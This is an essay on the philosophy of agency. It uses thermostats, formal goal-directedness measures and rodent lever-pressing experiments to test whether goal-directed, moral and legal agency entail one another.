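# Goal-directed, moral and legal agency: cases in which they come apart

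## Three meanings of "agent" and what a case can prove

In philosophy, law and computer science, an agent is roughly something that acts, but the three fields count different things as acting. A rat that presses a lever and gets a food pellet is an agent in one accepted sense, because it behaves in a way that gets it food. A man who promises to drive a friend to hospital and then stays at home to watch football is an agent in another sense. He had a good reason to keep his word and could have acted on it, so his friend can fairly blame him. When a company signs a ten-year lease on a warehouse, it is an agent in a third sense, and it owes rent because the law counts the signature as the company's own act.

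"Agent" can mean a goal-directed agent, a moral agent or a legal agent, and these meanings are easy to confuse. Someone might infer that anything that pursues goals must answer for what it does, or that a machine nobody can blame is not really doing anything. Each inference assumes that whatever has one form of agency also has another. Actual cases can test such assumptions, provided the meanings stay fixed throughout.

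### Goal-directed agency

A thing has goal-directed agency if its behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome. Causing a change is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* mentions a very broad sense in which anything that produces a change in something else acts on it, as acid acts on a coin, before turning to narrower senses. The same encyclopedia's entry on action illustrates the difference with a cat stalking a bird, which acts in a sense in which a fire does not.

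Accounts differ on what internal states and capacities the cat needs to be an agent. The standard conception in philosophy defines agency as the capacity for intentional action, which usually means action for a reason. The standard theory adds that beliefs, desires and intentions must cause the movement in the right way. Donald Davidson, whose work provided the basis for that theory, thought that only creatures with language have such attitudes, so on his view neither the cat nor the rat acts intentionally. Christian List's definition, which Fourie (2026) sets out in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, is less demanding and does not require language. For List, an agent needs states that encode how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of both.

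Other accounts of agency require even less. Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain behaviour as well as a desire can. Daniel Dennett holds that we can appropriately ascribe beliefs and desires to a thing when doing so lets us predict its behaviour. A simple device may count as an agent on one of these accounts but not on another, so anyone who draws a conclusion about its agency has to say which account they are using.

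### Moral agency and moral status

A moral agent can act on moral reasons, and for that reason others can fairly praise or blame it for what it does. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, describes the capacity as one of acting in accordance with morality and of responding to and deliberating upon moral reasons. "Moral" here is the opposite of "non-moral", not of "immoral". The man who stayed at home exercised his moral agency badly, but he did exercise it. If a flood had closed the road, his friend would have had nothing to blame him for. (How much understanding and self-control a being needs before blame is fair is a further question, and the answer probably comes in degrees.)

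Moral status, unlike moral agency, concerns who can be wronged rather than who can do wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines having moral status as counting morally in one's own right, at least to some extent. A rabbit has moral status if there is a moral reason not to hurt it that concerns the rabbit itself and not its owner's feelings. Such reasons apply to moral agents, and the encyclopedia's examples of these are a human and an intelligent Martian.

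Most adults are moral agents and also matter morally, which is why the two are easy to confuse. Most people think a newborn matters as much as anyone, but nobody blames it for crying. The term "moral person" adds to the confusion because, as Kurki points out, writers mostly use it for moral agents, but some use it for beings that matter morally without being agents. Confusing the two can do harm in both directions. Evidence that pigs feel pain bears on how people should treat them, but doesn't settle whether anyone could fairly blame a pig. And even if a pig can't be blamed for anything, that doesn't excuse mistreating it.

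### Legal agency, legal personhood and the parts of the legal notion

Legal agency is the capacity to create, change or end rights and duties, or to incur liability, by acts that count as one's own. It differs from legal personhood, which is the status of being able to hold rights or duties under a legal system. Fourie describes personhood as a status that the law confers, and agency as an ability to alter rights and duties by acting, even unintentionally. A newborn, for example, is a legal person and can own a house, but lacks the legal agency to sell it.

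Fourie also separates legal from moral agency, starting from Kant. On this reading, law concerns the outward form of people's dealings with one another, while morality concerns their motives. An entity might therefore fall short of the demanding standard for moral agency and still act with legal consequences. Fourie's typology is helpful but incomplete, because it sorts agency into moral and legal and has no separate category for goal pursuit.

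Kurki further divides legal personhood into passive and active kinds, using two imaginary people as examples. Mari is an infant. The law protects her life and body, she can own property, others can make contracts in her name, and if someone injures her, a representative can sue on her behalf. Kurki calls her a passive legal person. Solveig is an adult. She has the same legal protections and rights as Mari, but she can also run her own affairs without a representative, and courts can hold her responsible for crimes and for harm she causes. She is therefore both a passive and an active legal person.

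The comparison distinguishes holding rights, bearing liability, and changing one's own legal position by one's own act, which lawyers often call legal capacity. Mari has only the first and Solveig has all three, so the pair cannot show whether liability and capacity are separable. Slavery in the American South before the Civil War shows that liability can exist without the capacity to contract. Slaves could not make enforceable contracts, had very few rights, and for most purposes were not persons in law, yet criminal law treated them as persons who could be guilty. Fourie describes legal agency as an ability of legal persons, which builds full personhood into the definition. The example gives a reason not to do this, since whether something can incur liability without being a person in law should be settled by examining the case rather than by definition.

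The terms vary between legal systems, and "legal capacity" is the most confusing of them. In the Federal Ministry of Justice's English version of the German Civil Code, a human being's "legal capacity" begins on the completion of birth (section 1), so the phrase there means the ability to hold rights. The code covers the power to act separately. Under section 104, a child under seven lacks what another translation calls "legal competence". A six-year-old in Germany therefore has legal capacity in the code's sense but not in the sense of a power to change one's own legal position. What follows concerns only the second sense.

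In international disability law, "legal capacity" covers both holding rights and duties and exercising them with legal effect. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in its *General comment No. 1* (2014), calls the first "legal standing" and the second "legal agency", and says that for human beings the two "cannot be separated". This is better read as a demand that states not grant people legal standing while withholding legal agency. As a description it would be false, since the Committee itself notes that some laws let people with disabilities own property but do not always respect what they do when they buy and sell it.

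The Committee also distinguishes both strands from mental capacity, meaning a person's decision-making skills. This distinction matters for every case below because legal agency, unlike a rat's pursuit of food, depends on what a legal system recognises. A legislature can therefore grant or remove it without changing anything in the person's mind.

### The agent who acts for a principal

In the law of agency, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a case in which a sponsor put $8,000 into a website whose operator published an allegedly defamatory message. Although the sponsor had contributed money and expected to benefit, the operator was not the sponsor's agent, because the sponsor had no right to control what appeared on the site.

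When there is such a relationship, the law can treat the agent's act, and sometimes the agent's knowledge, as the principal's. This is called attribution, and it is how the company leased its warehouse. A company cannot physically sign a lease, so a director signed for it. Lawyers would call the director the agent and the company the principal, but the signature changed the company's legal position, and the director does not owe the rent. Calling the company a legal agent therefore means that it can acquire rights and duties of its own, not that it was working for somebody.

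A person can also fit one of the two legal ideas without fitting the other. DeMott explains that a minor with a minimum of physical and mental ability can bind a principal to a transaction that would not bind the minor personally. The common law does require the agent to be a person, meaning something able to hold rights and owe obligations. DeMott concludes that a computer program cannot be an agent of this kind. It is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

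Software companies nonetheless sell "AI agents", and much of the writing about them has to begin by distinguishing the word's meanings. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) compare the legal definition with one from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook of artificial intelligence, in which a rational agent selects the action expected to maximise its performance measure. The textbook definition requires neither a principal nor consent. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on ethics for software engineers, likewise treats "agentic" as a technical term and distinguishes it from agency in philosophy.

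*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) also distinguishes two senses of "agent", one concerning a system's capabilities and one "legal and philosophical". The second adds a capacity to take moral responsibility for what one does. This distinction is real, but it groups legal agency with moral agency. If Fourie is right, the two are separate, and something could act in law without any capacity for moral responsibility. Cases might help settle this disagreement, since definitions alone will not.

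### What one case can refute

Say that A entails B if nothing could have A and lack B. With three forms of agency there are six claims of this kind, since each form might entail either of the others:

- goal-directed agency entails moral agency, or legal agency;
- moral agency entails goal-directed agency, or legal agency;
- legal agency entails goal-directed agency, or moral agency.

One clear case of A without B refutes "A entails B", because the claim covers every possible case and anything that exists is possible. An invented case could also refute it, but an opponent could reply that the invented thing is impossible, which nobody can say of a real ship. A single legal system is enough for the same reason. If German law gives six-year-olds rights without the power to contract, then holding rights does not entail having that power, whatever the law is in other countries.

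Confirming cases cannot prove that one kind of agency entails another. Even if a thousand adults pursue goals and are morally responsible for their conduct, something else may pursue goals without being morally responsible for anything. Proving the entailment requires an argument from what the first kind of agency is.

A single case can refute an entailment in only one direction. Something with legal agency but no moral agency would refute the claim that legal agency entails moral agency. Refuting the converse would take a moral agent who cannot act in law. A thing that has one form of agency but lacks the other two refutes two such claims at once.

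Every such case depends on the claims that the thing has A and that it lacks B, and anyone who rejects either one can still hold that A entails B. For example, people who think that companies cannot act on moral reasons will see the company as a legal agent but not a moral one, while those who think that companies can will see it as both, and so won't accept it as a counterexample. The two sides then have to argue about whether the case has been described correctly.

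There are fair and unfair ways to reject a description. Someone who already held Davidson's view of intentional action before considering the rat can consistently deny that the rat is an agent in that sense. But it is unfair to grant that the rat pursues food, notice that nobody blames rats, and then claim that *real* goal pursuit requires a conscience. This saves the entailment from A to B by writing B into the definition of A, which makes the claim true by definition but uninformative about rats.

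Finally, "A does not entail B" is a much weaker claim than "A is irrelevant to B". A driving licence does not entail the ability to drive, because a driver who went blind last week may still have a valid one. But a licence is good evidence that its holder can drive, and the ability to drive is the reason examiners grant licences. One form of agency can likewise be evidence of another, the reason for granting it, or one part of it. Kurki holds, for instance, that active legal personhood requires a certain degree of agency, because using contracts requires some understanding of legal norms. A creature that pursues goals but cannot make a contract is no objection to that view. It would show that pursuing goals is not sufficient for making contracts, and Kurki does not suggest that it is.

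## Thermostats and other simple controllers: the least that goal pursuit requires

A thermostat is a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a room near a chosen temperature. Philosophers and computer scientists often use it to test how little goal pursuit requires, because it reliably brings about an outcome with a very simple mechanism. Hardly anyone thinks that a thermostat can deserve blame or make a contract. If it has goals, then two of the six entailments fail, because goal-directed agency entails neither moral nor legal agency. Whether it has goals depends on the account of goal-directed agency, and accounts differ more on thermostats than on almost any other case.

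### How a feedback controller works

Suppose someone turns the dial to 20 degrees. This is the set point. A sensor measures the room at 18 degrees, and the controller subtracts the measurement from the set point to get an error of 2 degrees. In the simplest design, a positive error turns the heater on. The room then warms up and the error shrinks. When the error reaches zero the heater goes off, the room slowly loses heat through the walls, and the cycle starts again. (Real thermostats leave a small gap between the "on" and "off" temperatures, so that the heater doesn't click on and off every few seconds.)

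Better controllers adjust the strength of the correction. A common design sets the heater's power $u$ from the error $e$ by the rule

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The three terms respond to the current error, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. The constants $K$ set the weight of each term.

Both designs use negative feedback, meaning the correction reduces the error that caused it. If someone opens a window, the room cools, the error grows and the heater runs for longer, although nothing in the device represents windows. A timer that starts the heater at six every morning has no such loop, so it runs the heater even when the house is already warm.

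Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that behaviour controlled in this way is purposeful, in machines as much as in animals. They defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that may be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

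Only some machines are purposeful under this definition. A clock runs in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target has its purpose built in, because signals from the target keep correcting its course. The torpedo is the paper's example, but a thermostat also fits the definition, with a match between the room's temperature and the dial setting as the final condition. A timer, like a clock, does not fit it.

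The idea also explains one way that pursuing a goal can fail. If a machine that chases a moving light overcorrects, it swings too far one way, then further the other way, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, who have a purpose but faulty feedback, so their hand swings more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouth.

The weak point is the phrase "may be interpreted", which they admitted was vague. A determined observer can interpret almost anything as having a goal. Later writers have tried to specify when that interpretation is justified.

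### When a goal helps to predict behaviour

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that ascribing beliefs and wants to a thing is justified when doing so predicts its behaviour. He calls this method the intentional stance. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. On his view, anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity this way really is a believer. The method works for thermostats, since one can predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room has reached the temperature it "wants".

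Dennett argues that the intentional stance tells us nothing new about a lectern. We can predict that it will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to, but we already knew it would stay there and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The stance is more useful for a thermostat, since someone who has never opened one can use it to predict what the thermostat will do on an unusually cold night, although an engineer can make the same prediction from the wiring.

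Dennett accepts this about engineers, but doesn't think it makes belief a matter of opinion. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something real, because the stockbroker could have ordered the same shares with many different movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. This is a good reason to ascribe beliefs and desires to stockbrokers, but a much weaker reason to ascribe them to thermostats, because a thermostat has only one way to warm a room.

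Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, turns this difference into a requirement. Under his "unity condition", we may explain behaviour by goals only when the goal unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal that gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, meets the condition because getting food is the only thing that links the episodes. A thermostat fails because one kind of input always produces one kind of output. The condition applies equally to animals. A sea creature would fail it if its only way of feeding were to wave its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detected a certain chemical.

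Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold our attention. It has no concept of heat, and the same mechanism with different attachments could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines engineers improving it by adding an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography from which it can infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the mechanism could do and makes it clearer what its internal states are about. Dennett finds no magic moment at which real representation begins. Bennett also thinks it is a matter of degree, but adds that some things don't qualify at all.

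Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two ways of describing a system. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" description names a goal and works out the behaviour from it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, give to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions. In one version, each description starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. A description that is ten bits shorter therefore starts with about a thousand times the weight.

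A falling stone counts as a device because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its curved path. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is more likely to count as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights. The thermostat is a borderline case, which Orseau and colleagues call the knife edge. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent should be near one half. That probability means that its behaviour gives little reason to prefer either description, not that it is half an agent.

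### Scoring a thermostat

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice $D$ made after sensing $S$, the score of a policy $\pi$ (the rule that the system actually follows) is

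$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln \pi'(D\mid S) - \ln\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $U$ is the goal, written as a utility function, and $n$ is the number of options. The predictions come from the policies $\pi'$, one for each level of success at the goal that a system could reach. Each policy reaches its level while being otherwise as random as possible. A clumsy system can count as pursuing a goal because the measure uses the level of competence that best predicts the system's behavior. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". For a system that makes several choices, it is the sum over all of them.

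Now let the room be cold or warm (below or above the set point) with equal chance, and let the heater be on or off. The goal gives +1 when the heater is on in a cold room or off in a warm one, and −1 otherwise. If the thermostat is right with probability $p$, and the predicting policy is right with probability $q$, the formula becomes

$$\max_q\,\left[\,p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)\,\right] + \ln 2$$

The best choice is $q = p$. A perfect thermostat has $p = 1$, so the bracket is zero and the score is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If the thermostat is right 90% of the time, the bracket is $0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 = -0.325$, and the score falls to 0.37. A heater stuck on is right half the time, no better than chance, and scores 0.

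| Device | How often it is right | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 100% | 0.69 |
| Unreliable thermostat | 90% | 0.37 |
| Heater stuck on | 50% | 0 |
| Thermostat wired backwards | 0% | 0.69 |

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right to find cheese. The mouse scores 0.69 if it always finds the cheese and 0.19 if it finds it 80% of the time. A thermostat that makes one choice between two options and never gets it wrong also scores 0.69. The score grows with the number of choices, so a thermostat that made 24 decisions a day could reach 16.6. That would not show that it was more of an agent than the mouse, because the score measures the evidence against random behaviour, and a longer record can hold more evidence.

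The backwards thermostat heats warm rooms and leaves cold ones alone. It scores as high as the working one because the measure doesn't distinguish being wrong every time from being right every time, since both are equally unlikely to be accidents. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could multiply the score by −1 whenever a system does worse than chance, which would give the backwards thermostat −0.69.

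The score also depends on factors outside the device. In a house where the room is cold 90% of the time, a heater stuck on is right 90% of the time and scores 0.37, the same as the unreliable thermostat. If the goal were instead to make the room as hot as possible, the stuck heater would score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the circumstances in which we observe a system and on which outcomes we measure. They suggest that deliberately changing the system's circumstances might separate real goals from apparent ones.

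### Swapping the heater for a cooler

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a test of this kind in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse goes right, where the cheese usually is. If experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to find this out, it starts going left, which shows that it was going right because that led to cheese. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

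Suppose an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat alone. When the room drops to 18 degrees, the thermostat closes its switch as before. The cooler starts and the room drops to 17. The error is now larger, so the switch stays closed and the room keeps getting colder. The thermostat never adapts, so it isn't an agent on this definition. The score in the table is 0.69 both before and after the swap, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

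Kenton and colleagues add that the answer changes if we include the process that created the thermostat. If its designers had known that the switch would run a cooler, they would have made it close in warm rooms instead. The thermostat and its designers together do adapt, so the combination is an agent. They say the same of most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The training process as a whole passes the test, but the policy is frozen once training stops and then fails it. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

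This seems right as an explanation of why thermostats are so well suited to their job, but it doesn't show that the thermostat itself has a goal, because the same reasoning would give a goal to a plug. A plumber who cuts a plug to fit a pipe would have cut a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the plug pass the test together, yet nobody thinks that the plug is trying to stop the water. Combining the thermostat with its engineers also doesn't help separate the three forms of agency, because engineers can deserve blame and sign contracts, so only the thermostat by itself could be a dissociation case.

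A slightly better thermostat might meet Kenton and colleagues' definition by itself. It could check which way the temperature moves after its switch closes, and reverse its rule if the room is getting further from the set point. It would then adapt to the cooler without help from its designers. This would take a little more circuitry and nothing resembling a mind, so the definition is not very demanding, even though an ordinary thermostat fails it.

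Their method can find an agent only after the modeller has labelled some variables as "mechanisms", meaning the rules by which other variables behave. MacDermott and colleagues show that this labelling can change the result, since the same mouse counts as an agent when the model includes the labels and doesn't when it leaves them out. Kenton and colleagues, in turn, object that the method of Orseau and colleagues looks only at what a system actually does, and so could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. They add that for a system with a single on-off choice, every description is already so short that a goal can't shorten it. The thermostat is close to this case.

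### Accounts that require more than control

Many writers think all of this sets the standard too low. The standard AI textbook lists the thermostat as a "simple reflex agent", but *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the term "agent" for systems that model the world, compare the consequences of different actions and choose the best, none of which a thermostat does. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes it as a "delegated system" instead of an agent, because it holds to its set point but can't assess whether the temperature matters or revise what it does.

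*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, even about modern thermostats that use the three-term rule above. It argues partly that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence about goal pursuit. People may be reluctant because the thermostat feels nothing, or because nobody could reason with it or hold it responsible, and these reasons concern other senses of "agent". The better argument is that a thermostat cannot consider alternatives. Still, one could argue that a sensor reading and a set point are the two kinds of state that Christian List's definition requires.

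Other critics focus less on what a system represents than on whose goal it pursues. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) require an agent to be distinct from its surroundings, to be the source of its own activity, and to regulate that activity by norms, which they trace to self-maintenance. They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adjusts its interactions with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. Even a very simple protocell can meet this definition, but a thermostat can't, because holding the room at 20 degrees does nothing to build or repair the thermostat, and 20 degrees is the right temperature only because someone set it.

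*A Matter of Time* (2026) draws the same contrast between a target a designer assigns to a machine and the goal a living thing generates for itself, which is to remain viable. According to the paper, keeping oneself viable is goal-directed, but agency in the strong sense also requires adjusting one's behaviour in light of what has not happened yet.

But the origin of a goal can't alone determine whether something is pursuing it. A soldier who takes a bridge gets the goal from an officer and may die reaching it, yet is plainly pursuing it. Defenders of the self-maintenance view can reply that the soldier could take on the officer's goal only by being a living thing with something at stake. This may be correct, but it is a theory about where goals ultimately come from. Someone who uses "goal-directed" only for behaviour organised around an outcome does not have to accept it.

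### Whether the answer depends on the observer

With so many verdicts on one small device, it is natural to wonder whether there is a fact to be right about. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that there isn't one until somebody chooses a frame of reference. They take four conditions for agency, mostly from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on a choice:

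- **Boundary.** The system might be the switch on the wall, or the switch with its sensor and boiler.
- **Source of action.** Whether the system originates its actions depends on which causal variables the observer puts in the model.
- **Goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20", so something has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
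- **Adaptation.** A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, but it follows the same rule throughout. An observer can count either fact as the one that matters.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system in their framework has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. The existence of such an interpretation therefore isn't enough to distinguish a thermostat from a rock.

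Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a system fits the observer's model of it. They argue in part that the same goal can be described in more or less detail. A thermostat's behaviour might fit "20 degrees", "20 degrees by breakfast" and "whatever the owner finds comfortable" equally well, and an observer has to choose one of these before scoring how goal-directed the thermostat is.

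Looking inside a system may not settle whether it is goal-directed. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) treated sparse training feedback as a mark of goal-directedness. They trained a classifier to predict from a language model's internal activity whether its feedback had been sparse or dense, with some success. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying the task. The two experiments used different data, so the second doesn't overturn the first. But Rajcic and Søgaard's explanation, that very different mechanisms can serve the same goal, is plausible. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees with either a metal strip that bends as it warms or a microchip, and the two have no obvious internal similarity.

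Still, a result can depend on a frame without being up to the observer. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and both are facts. Likewise, once someone has fixed the goal and the mix of cold and warm rooms, the working thermostat scores 0.69 and the stuck heater scores 0, no matter who calculates the scores. Dennett similarly says that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is objective. The claim "thermostats have goals" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which account of goals they are using, and the completed claim can be true or false.

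### What follows for moral and legal agency

If a thermostat has goals, as it does in Dennett's thin sense, pursuing goals doesn't entail moral or legal agency. Suppose the heating fails on a freezing night and an elderly tenant dies. People might blame the landlord who ignored her complaints or the installer who crossed the wires, but they can't fairly blame the thermostat, because no moral reason could affect when its switch closes.

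A thermostat is not a legal agent either; it is only an instrument, like DeMott's typewriter. This is slightly less obvious, because a thermostat that runs the boiler all night increases what the household owes for gas. But the debt arises from the household's contract with the supplier, and a spell of cold weather would increase it too.

If a thermostat has no goals, it neither refutes nor supports the two entailments. Bennett, Kenton and Barandiaran can all fairly reject the case, since none of them builds a conscience or a legal status into the definition of a goal. But some of their accounts let in other cases that are just as simple. The thermostat that checks its own switch should satisfy Kenton's definition, and a protocell can satisfy Barandiaran's, but neither can be blamed or make a contract. Those who insist on Bennett's unity condition, or on a capacity to compare alternatives,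 need an example that can reach the same end in different ways and stop when the end is no longer worth reaching. Animals are the obvious candidates, and experiments in which rats stop working for a food that has lost its appeal suggest that some animals qualify.

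## Animals: pursuing goals without blame or a place in court

A hungry rat will learn to press a lever that delivers sugar pellets, but this doesn't show that it presses in order to get them. Each pellet might only have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and a movement of the paw. Seeing the lever would then trigger the press, much as a change in temperature triggers a thermostat. Psychologists can test this by changing how much the rat wants the pellets, or by changing whether pressing makes any difference to getting them.

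### Pressing a lever for the sake of food

Outcome devaluation makes a reward unattractive after an animal has learned to work for it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other group an aversion to the free food. The rats worked for sucrose pellets, and the aversion came from pairing a food with an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the others.

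The lever delivered no pellets in this test, so the rats could not learn on the spot that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. Sickness in general can't explain the result either, because both groups had developed an aversion, and later tests found the two aversions about equally strong.

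*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes a version of this experiment with two actions, in which animals press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter lets an animal eat its fill of one reward, then offers it both the lever and the chain, with no reward from either. The animal tends to do less of the action that used to produce the food it is now full of, whereas a merely tired animal would do less of both.

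The other test, contingency degradation, leaves the food as attractive as before and makes pressing pointless. One simple way to measure how much pressing matters is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{food}\mid\text{press}) - P(\text{food}\mid\text{no press})$$

Suppose a pellet arrives in 10% of the seconds in which the rat presses and never otherwise, so that $\Delta P = 0.1$. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that one also arrives in 10% of the seconds without a press. A press is still followed by food as often as before, but $\Delta P$ is now 0 and the rat gains nothing by pressing. Animals in such experiments press less. If food only strengthened whatever movement came before it, there would be no obvious reason for this drop.

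Together the tests check for something like the two kinds of state in Christian List's definition of an agent, one representing how things are and the other how the agent would like them to be. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) uses a rat at a lever as an everyday example of explaining behaviour by belief and desire. According to *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, an action is goal-directed only if the agent knows what the action causes and guides it with an internal representation of the desired outcome.

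An ordinary thermostat fails on both counts. Nobody can put it off 20 degrees except by turning the dial, and it doesn't adapt when a cooler replaces the heater. (Followers of Davidson, who deny beliefs and desires to creatures without language, owe some other account of how the rat combined the two facts.)

### When the same press becomes a habit

Animals don't always pass these tests, and a recent experiment on mice shows that the same action can pass at one stage of training and fail at another. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, a press produced a drink only after an unpredictable wait, averaging 30 seconds. One group spent two days on this stage and the other seven. Before each test, a mouse had 45 minutes of free access to either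 the flavour it had worked for or the other one. It could then press the lever for ten minutes, but got no reward.

The mice with two days' training pressed the lever much less when they had already had their fill of the flavour they had earned, while those with seven days' training pressed about equally often in both conditions. Manusky and colleagues then gave the mice a free drink every 20 seconds but restarted the wait whenever a mouse pressed, so the mice would get the most drinks by not pressing. The briefly trained mice pressed less, but the overtrained mice kept pressing and so got fewer drinks.

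Psychologists call the overtrained pattern a habit. The sight of the lever, or of the box containing it, triggers a press without any thought of the outcome. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, trace the finding to early work by Adams, in which overtrained animals kept working for a reward that had been paired with illness. People do something similar when they set out for a friend's house on a Saturday and find themselves driving to the office.

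A habit doesn't seem to erase the animal's knowledge of its goal. When Manusky and colleagues silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, with a drug, overtrained mice again pressed less for a flavour they had just had their fill of. Overtrained mice given the drug but lacking the receptor it acts on did not reduce their pressing in this way. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that surprising rewards or a change of surroundings can also restore goal-directed pressing.

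Long training doesn't reliably produce habits. Bouton and his colleagues rewarded rats for pressing a lever only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once the pellets had become aversive, which showed that their pressing was still goal-directed. Rats that can press throughout a session may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. The difference depended on how predictable the reward was. Rats formed a habit when every tone brought a pellet, but their pressing stayed goal-directed when only half of the tones did. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is certain.

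Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, are more cautious and treat the distinction between goal-directed and habitual action as a matter of degree. They note that an animal that keeps pressing a little may still partly want the food, since devaluation is often incomplete, or may be checking whether the lever works again. This is a fair warning about animals that press slightly less than before, but it is harder to apply to the overtrained mice, which kept pressing when each press delayed a drink.

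The same mouse can press a lever to get a drink one week and out of habit the next. In this strong sense, then, "goal-directed" describes particular behaviours, and it applies to the mouse only because some of its behaviours are goal-directed. That makes the question "is a mouse a goal-directed agent?" slightly misplaced. But having some such behaviours is enough to make the mouse a better test than the thermostat of whether goal-directed agency entails moral or legal agency, because nobody can object that the mouse's goal pursuit is just the wiring of a switch.

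### Moral motives without responsibility

Nearly everyone agrees that animals can't fairly be blamed. The usual argument goes back to Kant, and Christine Korsgaard is its best-known recent defender. The man who broke his promise to watch football could have asked himself whether wanting to watch it was a good enough reason. A dog that takes a roast off the table may want the meat, fear its owner, and act on the stronger feeling. But as far as anyone knows, it can't step back and ask whether wanting the meat justifies taking it. To blame someone is to tell them that they should have acted on a better reason, so it makes no sense to blame a creature that can't assess its reasons. Darwin held much the same view in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he described a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them.

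The lever experiments are consistent with this argument. They show that rats change what they do when they stop wanting something, but not that rats ever consider whether they ought to want it.

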